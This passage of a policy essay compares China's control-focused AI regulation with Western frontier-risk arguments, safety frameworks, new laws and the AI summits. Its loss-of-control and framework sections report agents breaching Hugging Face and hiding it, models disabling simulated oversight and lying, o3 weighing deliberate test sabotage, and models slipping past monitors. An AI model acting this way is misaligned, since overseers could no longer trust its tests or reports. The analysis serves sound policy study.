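The sample questions that China Media Project examined show how far political control extends. In them, Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity", academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism, and bad foreign opinion of China counts as a risk to national security. In a very small test, the researchers then asked three 2025 models, made by Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some and gave similar praise. The researchers reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so its answer probably came from the model's training and not from a filter on DeepSeek's Chinese website, which means foreign users of the model would get the same political content.

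A model that fails cannot legally open to the public until its developer corrects it. If a service breaks the rules after launch, the regulator can order corrections or suspend it. Lee thinks this worries Chinese developers most from day to day, since a politically sensitive answer can put their future business at risk. The regulator also pursues people who misuse AI. Guangming Daily reported in September 2026 that it had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalised 49,000 accounts and acted against some 2,400 websites and apps in a campaign against false information and impersonation.

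### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in the internet regulator's own magazine. It is an unusually full public statement from the head of an intelligence service. The section on risks has six categories, in this order:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. Chen considers this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
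2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and writes malware faster, so attackers need less skill and money. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products. Chen also mentions open-source agents, popular in early 2026, that could let outsiders take control of a user's device.
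4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use their lead in chips and models to hold others back, through blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, automated decisions make it unclear who is responsible, and the law is falling behind.
6. **Warfare.** AI is moving from a supporting part to a key one. Chen cites its use for intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

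The six do not include loss of control over an advanced model, biological weapons or industrial accidents. Cyberattacks, which rank second, come closest to the concerns of people focused on frontier risk, but Chen seems to worry mainly about who has these capabilities and whom they will attack.

The order fits the role of Chen's ministry, which is to protect the Party from spies and subversion. A minister of emergency management would presumably have put a different category first. But political security also comes first in Chinese security policy as a whole and in the internet regulator's tests. The fourth category is the most revealing, because it treats other countries' technology controls as an AI risk. By this logic, an American policy of keeping advanced chips out of China on safety grounds would add to China's AI risks.

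According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on the research, development and use of AI. Chen does not propose slowing development, and also calls for more research on chips and software. This research fits Chen's account of the problem, since a country cannot fully control technology that it has to buy from its rivals.

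### Control and speed

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, draws a wider conclusion from the essay. In Lee's account, Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast developers should advance compared with our ability to test and secure what they build. The Chinese argue about control and speed, and ask whether AI will spread so fast that the Party loses command of information, data and social order. In China, "speed" also refers to how quickly people adopt AI, and industrial policy puts great weight on this as well as on how quickly the models improve.

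Lee sorts the bureaucracy accordingly. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator push for control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry push for speed. Lee admits the division is imperfect. The industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI-generated content, for instance, and all these agencies answer to the same Party leadership. Some Chinese scientists and officials do work on frontier risks, but they appear to have much less authority than either camp.

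Lee's group has a stake in this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names it among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of racing China. People who favour a race have some reason to stress that Beijing does not share American fears. But most of Lee's argument can be checked against Chinese policy, and it holds up well. Chen put political security first, as do the filing tests, and the AI Plus targets are about adoption.

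*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". People who think the government is moving too fast, or that its censorship is the real danger, have few safe ways to say so. Lee's two sides therefore represent an argument among officials, and we can learn little from them about what worries Chinese engineers or the public would raise if they could speak freely.

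Xi has also gone further than Lee's scheme would suggest. In the July speech he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in English in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Control of AI and control of society may be easier to combine than Americans expect, since both involve monitoring and early warning. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's imagined response to a rogue AI as simple: pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. A state that can do this has some reason for confidence, but the plan would fail if the model had already copied itself to servers abroad, or if it was so good at deception that nobody knew to pull the plug.

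### Growth, self-reliance and access

Chinese officials make their strongest case when they talk about the harm of waiting. Xi called AI a new engine of world economic growth that is moving from the digital world into the physical one. China is still much poorer per person than the United States. AI Plus includes medical diagnosis, teaching and care for the elderly, and a delay would hurt the people who need these services. Someone who wants China to give up these benefits has to show that the danger is real and that a pause would reduce it. So far most of the evidence for the danger has come from American companies, which are China's competitors.

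Self-reliance strengthens the argument. Washington already limits what China can buy, so Chinese leaders know that a rival would use its technology against them. If they agreed to slow down and the agreement then collapsed, they would be behind and still short of chips. A domestic industry would help protect them from that, and Beijing would want very strong guarantees before giving up any of it.

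The argument from access is that open models help other countries benefit from AI. Xi asked in Shanghai how everyone could benefit when the gap between countries keeps widening, and encouraged developers to open their models. The AI Plus policy also puts particular value on open-source AI, according to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*. A hospital in a poor country can download an open model, adapt it to a local language and run it without asking anyone's permission. With a closed American model, it has to keep paying, and the company or the US government can cut it off. Such access is a real benefit, even though it also spreads Chinese technology and, as the Uyghur test suggests, Chinese political answers.

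The two positions conflict directly over closed models. Chen lists closed-source products among the tools of monopoly. Many people who hold the frontier-risk view regard closed weights as a basic precaution, since a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall an open one from everyone who has downloaded it. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the model is. Xi plainly has the better argument for a model that helps a nurse with paperwork, but giving everyone a model that could help a small group make a virus is much harder to defend.

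### Does content control help with dangerous models?

Critics object that this political testing does not make dangerous models safer. A model could pass every question on Taiwan and still explain how to attack a power station. The 31 risks in TC260's 2024 document fall under five headings: socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The drafters also asked developers to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for models helping with malware or biological weapons, but they set no tests for any of these risks.

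There is some evidence that the gap is real. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

China Media Project goes further and argues that political control is itself part of the danger. Some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. There is also a technical worry that training a model to give evasive answers on some subjects teaches it to withhold what it knows, when people may later need to trust it.

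Defenders of the system can reply that filing gives the state power over every public model. The regulator already has the legal authority to block a release, a testing routine and the power to suspend a service. It could quickly add questions about viruses or malware to its test questions without a new law. Developers could also build on existing work, because training a model to refuse a request for a weapon uses much the same techniques as training it to refuse a political question. The US government has no comparable power to keep a model off the market until it passes a test.

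This reply is right about the state's authority, which is valuable because Beijing could probably take every Chinese chatbot offline within hours in an emergency. But a list of questions is a weak test of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network has to give it tools, time and a network to attack. Filing also comes late, just before a service opens to the public. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without filing it, and an AI system that helps to write its own successor might first escape its developers' control during that period. Even a regulator who wanted to use filing against catastrophic risk would have to require it much earlier in development.

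## The Western frontier-risk case: prevent catastrophe before it happens

People who hold the frontier-risk view want checks much earlier in a model's life than Chinese filing provides. Their argument goes like this:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.
2. Some of these capabilities would help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and others would help a model escape human control.
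3. The harm could be enormous and permanent. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, or a model that has copied itself to servers around the world.
4. Societies have mostly made technology safe by learning from accidents, which does not work if the first accident is bad enough.
5. Developers should therefore test for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place before they release a model, and in some cases before they finish training it or start using it themselves.

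The argument can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic that killed 10 million people. The expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, more than five years of workplace deaths in China at the 2025 rate. But nobody knows the real probability. If it were one in a million, the expected toll would be ten deaths, and it would be hard to justify holding back a model that helps doctors.

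AI capabilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence of harm. A government that acts early may get stuck with useless rules, and one that waits may leave its people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The governments at Bletchley started this series of reports, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the current one. The report recommends no policy. Supporters of the frontier-risk view prefer to act early because a pandemic, unlike a bad rule, cannot be reversed.

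### Help with biological and chemical weapons

The main fear here is that a model could guide someone without the necessary skill through making a weapon. Laboratory work depends on practical know-how that textbooks leave out, and models can now supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model now well behind the frontier, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to design the whole genome of a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria.

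Good advice from an AI model may not be enough to build a working weapon, so researchers also run "uplift studies". They give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do. Since an experiment with real weapons could break national laws and treaties, participants usually do something harmless that takes similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially.

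In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had no definitive proof of the danger, but Anthropic, for one, could not rule it out. Specialised biological tools have much less protection. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards.

There is strong evidence that models contain enough knowledge to be dangerous, but little evidence that a beginner could use it to kill many people, because an attacker still has to get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures. Even so, this threat fits the third step of the argument best, since an epidemic could spread around the world before anyone knew where it had started.

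### Cyberattack

There is far more real-world evidence on cyberattacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, plus others that were already there. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, and that people had stepped in only for critical decisions.

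By 2026 the US government was worried enough to intervene in model releases. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. It then had OpenAI limit the first version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model's capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. These were checks before release, much as the frontier-risk argument recommends, but officials arranged them case by case. China's Minister of State Security is also worried about Mythos, so the two governments share at least some fears about this threat.

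Cyberattacks fit the third step less well than viruses do. Most victims can restore their systems, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A cyberattack would be a catastrophe if it cut off a large population's power or water for a long time, but no AI-assisted attack has yet done that.

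### Loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system only if it is capable of undermining their control, has a tendency to do so, and runs somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

The tendency can arise from training, without malice or consciousness, because developers reward results and may end up rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended. The worry is that a more capable system would also resist correction, since a correction would stop it from reaching its goal.

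Until 2026 most of the evidence came from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. An instruction like that encourages misbehaviour, so the experiment is better evidence that models can behave this way than that they tend to. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a real loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. They also noted that the length of tasks agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

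Then, during a test by OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, studied the breach and found that all three conditions had been present in a real system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Its gravest concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, co-chairs the panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the panel and the report are not fully independent.

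The British government's testers had a similar experience. In August they reported that agents in one of their cyber tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond the task. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how they paused their riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By October they could resume most of the work.

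In both cases the agents caused trouble during tests meant to make AI safer. A rule that applies only at release would have missed both incidents. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise describes risks as now emerging "during AI development itself".

Developers who cannot guarantee that an agent will behave must be able to catch it when it misbehaves. Usually they have a second AI model read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a British government study published on 2 December, tracked how well this monitoring can work as models improve. It found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

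The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. This shows that developers would have less chance of noticing if a future model tried to escape, but it is not evidence that these models want to, because they were following instructions.

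### Are these threats a distraction?

Western critics who regard catastrophic risk as a distraction have used the Hugging Face breach as a new example. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that a company failed to supervise its own test, and that the UN panel presented the company's misbehaviour as a technical mystery. Their preferred remedy is "tried-and-tested corporate liability".

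The panel partly agrees with them. It called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident and its immediate lesson. Liability would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but it has two weaknesses as the main protection. It can be hard to prove which design choice caused the harm, and companies pay only after the harm is done. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but the damage from a pandemic would be more than any company could pay for.

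The critics' argument about attention is stronger. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to focus on frontier risks, and said their work would complement broader assessments such as those of the new UN panel. The UN panel then chose loss of control for its first brief. Company safety frameworks also contain little about unlawful surveillance or sexual images made without consent, both of which already harm people.

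People who hold the frontier-risk view can answer that a government can do both. The EU's AI Act, for example, has rules on discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. They can also say that the threats are less speculative than they were at Bletchley, now that agents have attacked real targets. That is true of cyberattacks and small losses of control, but the argument that AI could cause mass deaths still rests on extrapolation.

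### How a frontier safety framework works

The companies were the first to turn the argument into rules, which they wrote for themselves. Their frontier safety frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments, which work in four steps.

The company first sets a **capability threshold**, a description of what would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes.

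Staff then **test** the model with questions and practical tasks, and specialists try to trick it into giving dangerous help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds **safeguards**, such as filters that block questions about weapons, closer monitoring of users and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

Finally, the company **decides** whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the safeguards are good enough. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company should not release a "High" risk model and should stop developing a "Critical" one.

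When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, for example, its tests had not established that the model had crossed the risk threshold for weapons of mass destruction. The company applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would establish this. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before anyone must act.

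The procedure has weaknesses. The same company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, usually while competitors are about to release their own models. Few AI frameworks state a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, although safety rules in aviation and nuclear power often do.

The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In one experiment, testers gave o3 questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that it might lose some of its abilities if it scored high. Its written reasoning included "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" If a model can fail a test on purpose, a low score is weak evidence that it is safe.

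### From company promises to law

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries, including the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are still voluntary, so no regulator or court can enforce them, and companies have kept earlier promises of this kind unevenly.

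The **European Union** went further with its AI Act, which has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

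The EU's code of practice sets out how to do this, and companies can follow it to show that they are obeying the Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that covers at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer then sends the European Commission a report on each model before releasing it. By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Meta and the large Chinese developers had not signed, but the Act still applies to them if they offer such models in Europe.

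The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the research group BISI on the report of the same name. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model.

**California's** SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That office also prepares for earthquakes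 and wildfires, so California, like China's emergency planners, treats AI as a possible public disaster. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to align more closely with SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, which is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

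The White House opposes state laws like these, but overriding them would take Congress or the courts, not just an executive order. Britain has no comparable statute. Its government promised in September 2026 to work towards principles and standards for secure development, and the AI Security Institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

These laws mostly require companies to write down their own precautions, follow them and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Unlike Chinese filing, none of them requires a developer to get the government's permission to release a model.

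### Would such rules freeze the lead?

Chinese critics often suspect that safety rules written by those leading in AI would keep them ahead. They have some grounds. American companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and lawmakers in Europe and California then made much of the content compulsory. The companies that helped invent the tests already have staff who know how to run them.

One reply is that rules based on thresholds restrict the leader first. The first company to build a model that can help make a virus has to stop and add safeguards, while its rivals can keep going until they reach the same point. That would narrow the lead, which is why Americans who want to win the race object to safety rules. The laws also exempt most smaller developers. Another reply is that China has its own interest in prevention, since an epidemic that began with an American model would reach China too.

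These replies are convincing for rules on testing and safeguards, but much less so for a general slowdown, such as Amodei's pacing proposal, or a cap on computing power, especially while Washington restricts China's supply of chips. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the United States says it wants shared safety while trying to stay ahead.

Even a threshold rule would affect the two countries unequally, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and users can strip the safeguards from an open model. An American company with a closed model could meet a rule on biological weapons by adding filters and monitoring its users. A Chinese company with an equally capable open model might have to stop publishing the weights, losing much of what has made its models popular abroad.

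## How the AI summits moved away from frontier risk

Chinese critics suspect that safety rules would protect the American lead, but China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Park declaration in November 2023. Both also signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, along with 88 other countries. By then the summits' focus had moved away from frontier risk. The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley declaration but not at all in the New Delhi one.

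### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the summit's declaration. They warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

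Their commitments were modest compared with this warning. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. The text published by the UK government leaves each government to write its own policies, which may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and does not require anyone to test a model or withhold one.

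China could sign this without putting the prevention of catastrophe ahead of growth, especially as the signatories also welcomed "development-orientated approaches" to help poorer countries develop their own AI. At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, called for giving development and security equal weight, much as Chinese officials do at home.

On the second day the hosts left Chinese officials out of a session on testing models for safety and security risks. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, none of them Chinese. The caution was understandable, because tests of whether a model can attack networks or help with weapons involve national secrets. But it meant that China, which had agreed the danger was real, had no part in the first joint plan to measure it.

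### Seoul, May 2024

At the next summit, the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, which made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text, which went further on frontier risk than any other summit document. They agreed to work out the point at which a model's capabilities would pose a "severe risk" without safeguards, and to develop joint guidelines for testing. The Independent gives the examples of helping someone to get or use chemical and biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception.

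China signed neither text. Its officials attended the ministers' meetings, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), but the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not list China as a signatory. The only Chinese signatory at Seoul was a company, Zhipu, which signed the developers' voluntary commitments.

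Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley declaration and are also missing from the ministers' list, so China's absence does not prove that it objected. Still, it may have objected because a common threshold, unlike the Bletchley declaration, would have given foreigners a standard for judging Chinese models.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities, listed in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, include open and trustworthy AI, avoiding market concentration, the future of work and the environment. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada also calls for open models and progress on the UN's development goals. The signatories praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not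 take up the Seoul thresholds.

ThePrint counted 58 countries as signatories, including China, plus the EU and the African Union. HCAMag gives a total of 64, perhaps because some signed late. The EU's member states had unanimously approved the text four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, apparently for quite different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Judging by Vice President Vance's speech at the summit, the Trump administration was more worried about regulation. The two refusals therefore do not both show opposition to AI safety.

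### New Delhi, February 2026, and Geneva next

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI resources. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories "take note of" a charter on access to basic AI resources and a collection of successful AI uses that other countries can copy.

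The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The closest passage is a short paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", in which the governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and say that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better.

Ninety countries, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it. Governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 were willing to endorse a text that left out that warning, even though the evidence of danger had since grown.

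The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it refers to how people use AI rather than what developers build. The organisers say they have left room for new developments. They have put the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, in charge of shaping the programme.

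### The American case for competition first

Vance set out the new American position in Paris three weeks after taking office. He told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states.

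Britain renamed its testing institute the AI Security Institute in the same week as the summit. Ministers told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave bias and free speech alone, so its work moved closer to frontier risk. The US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it has since become CAISSI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security", but the centre still tested models for cyber and biological dangers.

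The administration also opposed AI rules made by international bodies and US states. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The executive order against state AI laws followed in December, and Trump signed further orders on AI in June and September 2026.

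The argument for this policy starts from America's small lead. If AI will decide which country has the stronger military, the better cyber defences and the faster science, a government that slows its own companies may give a rival the advantage in all three. Washington could not easily verify a Chinese promise to slow down too, because a training run is much harder to detect than a missile silo.

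American developers publish safety frameworks, and journalists, courts and whistleblowers can expose those that break their promises. For that reason, someone who takes catastrophic risk very seriously might still prefer the first dangerous system to be built in the United States rather than in a country where critics have few safe ways to speak.

How much a rule would help China depends on the rule. Suppose the American lead is six months and a government review adds one month before each release. If developers keep training during the review, every model comes out a month late, and the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. A limit on training would reduce the lead more, because each model builds on the last and the delays add up. The competition argument is therefore strong against a one-sided pause but fairly weak against testing or incident reports. A rule that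 made companies protect their weights from theft would even help preserve the lead.

The argument also tends to rely on the rival being unregulated, although Chinese chatbots have to go through model filing. The administration has not followed its own doctrine consistently either, since it stepped in to limit the Anthropic and OpenAI releases in 2026.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump's own remarks varied considerably. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

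On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or "SI", was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which governments had to manage very carefully. He then rejected regulation, but accounts differ on what kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) and the Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

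A president who opposes robust regulation is against any strong rule, including an American one, whereas one who opposes "globalist" regulation has ruled out rules from international bodies but could still accept guardrails at home. The "globalist" version fits better with the remark in early November and with what Kratsios told the UN. Trump announced no new policy in either version.

Xi Jinping spoke at the same meeting, mostly about growth. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", urged other economies to use AI to upgrade their industries, and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. But he also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On that one point, Xi was closer to the Bletchley declaration than Trump was.

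### Where European governments differ

European governments have been much more willing to accept binding rules. On 15 May 2026 the EU ratified the first binding international treaty on AI, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is better evidence that Europeans accept international rules than that they put frontier risk first.

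The Swiss minister Albert Rösti expressed the same priorities at a UN meeting in July 2026, when he spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights on the internet. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wanted AI "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. An official from China's internet regulator would share his concern about disinformation, but probably few of the others. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), Rösti also asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, meaning one that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

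Britain fits neither camp neatly. It refused to sign the Paris summit statement and has no general AI law, but its AI Security Institute publishes some of the most detailed work on loss of control over AI.

### China's parallel track

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for AI to stay under human control and for governments to classify AI systems by risk. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. Chinese officials thus came to the first summit with a full position of their own, which combined AI safety with a complaint about American export controls.

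The government followed this with a 13-point action plan in July 2025. Much of the plan is about computing infrastructure, data, open-source development and help for poorer countries, but it also includes risk assessment and common safety standards. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference where the government released the plan.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the Chinese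 foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, which do not include the United States.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's purpose is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The planned work is mostly about development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees a larger prize in becoming the world's "norms-setter"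 on AI.

WAICO still exists mainly on paper. Its leadership and governance were unsettled soon after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it less than two weeks later, according to the Russian agency Sputnik. In remarks carried by Xinhua, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed China's ratification and spoke of getting the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, but did not mention dangerous capabilities.

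### The United Nations

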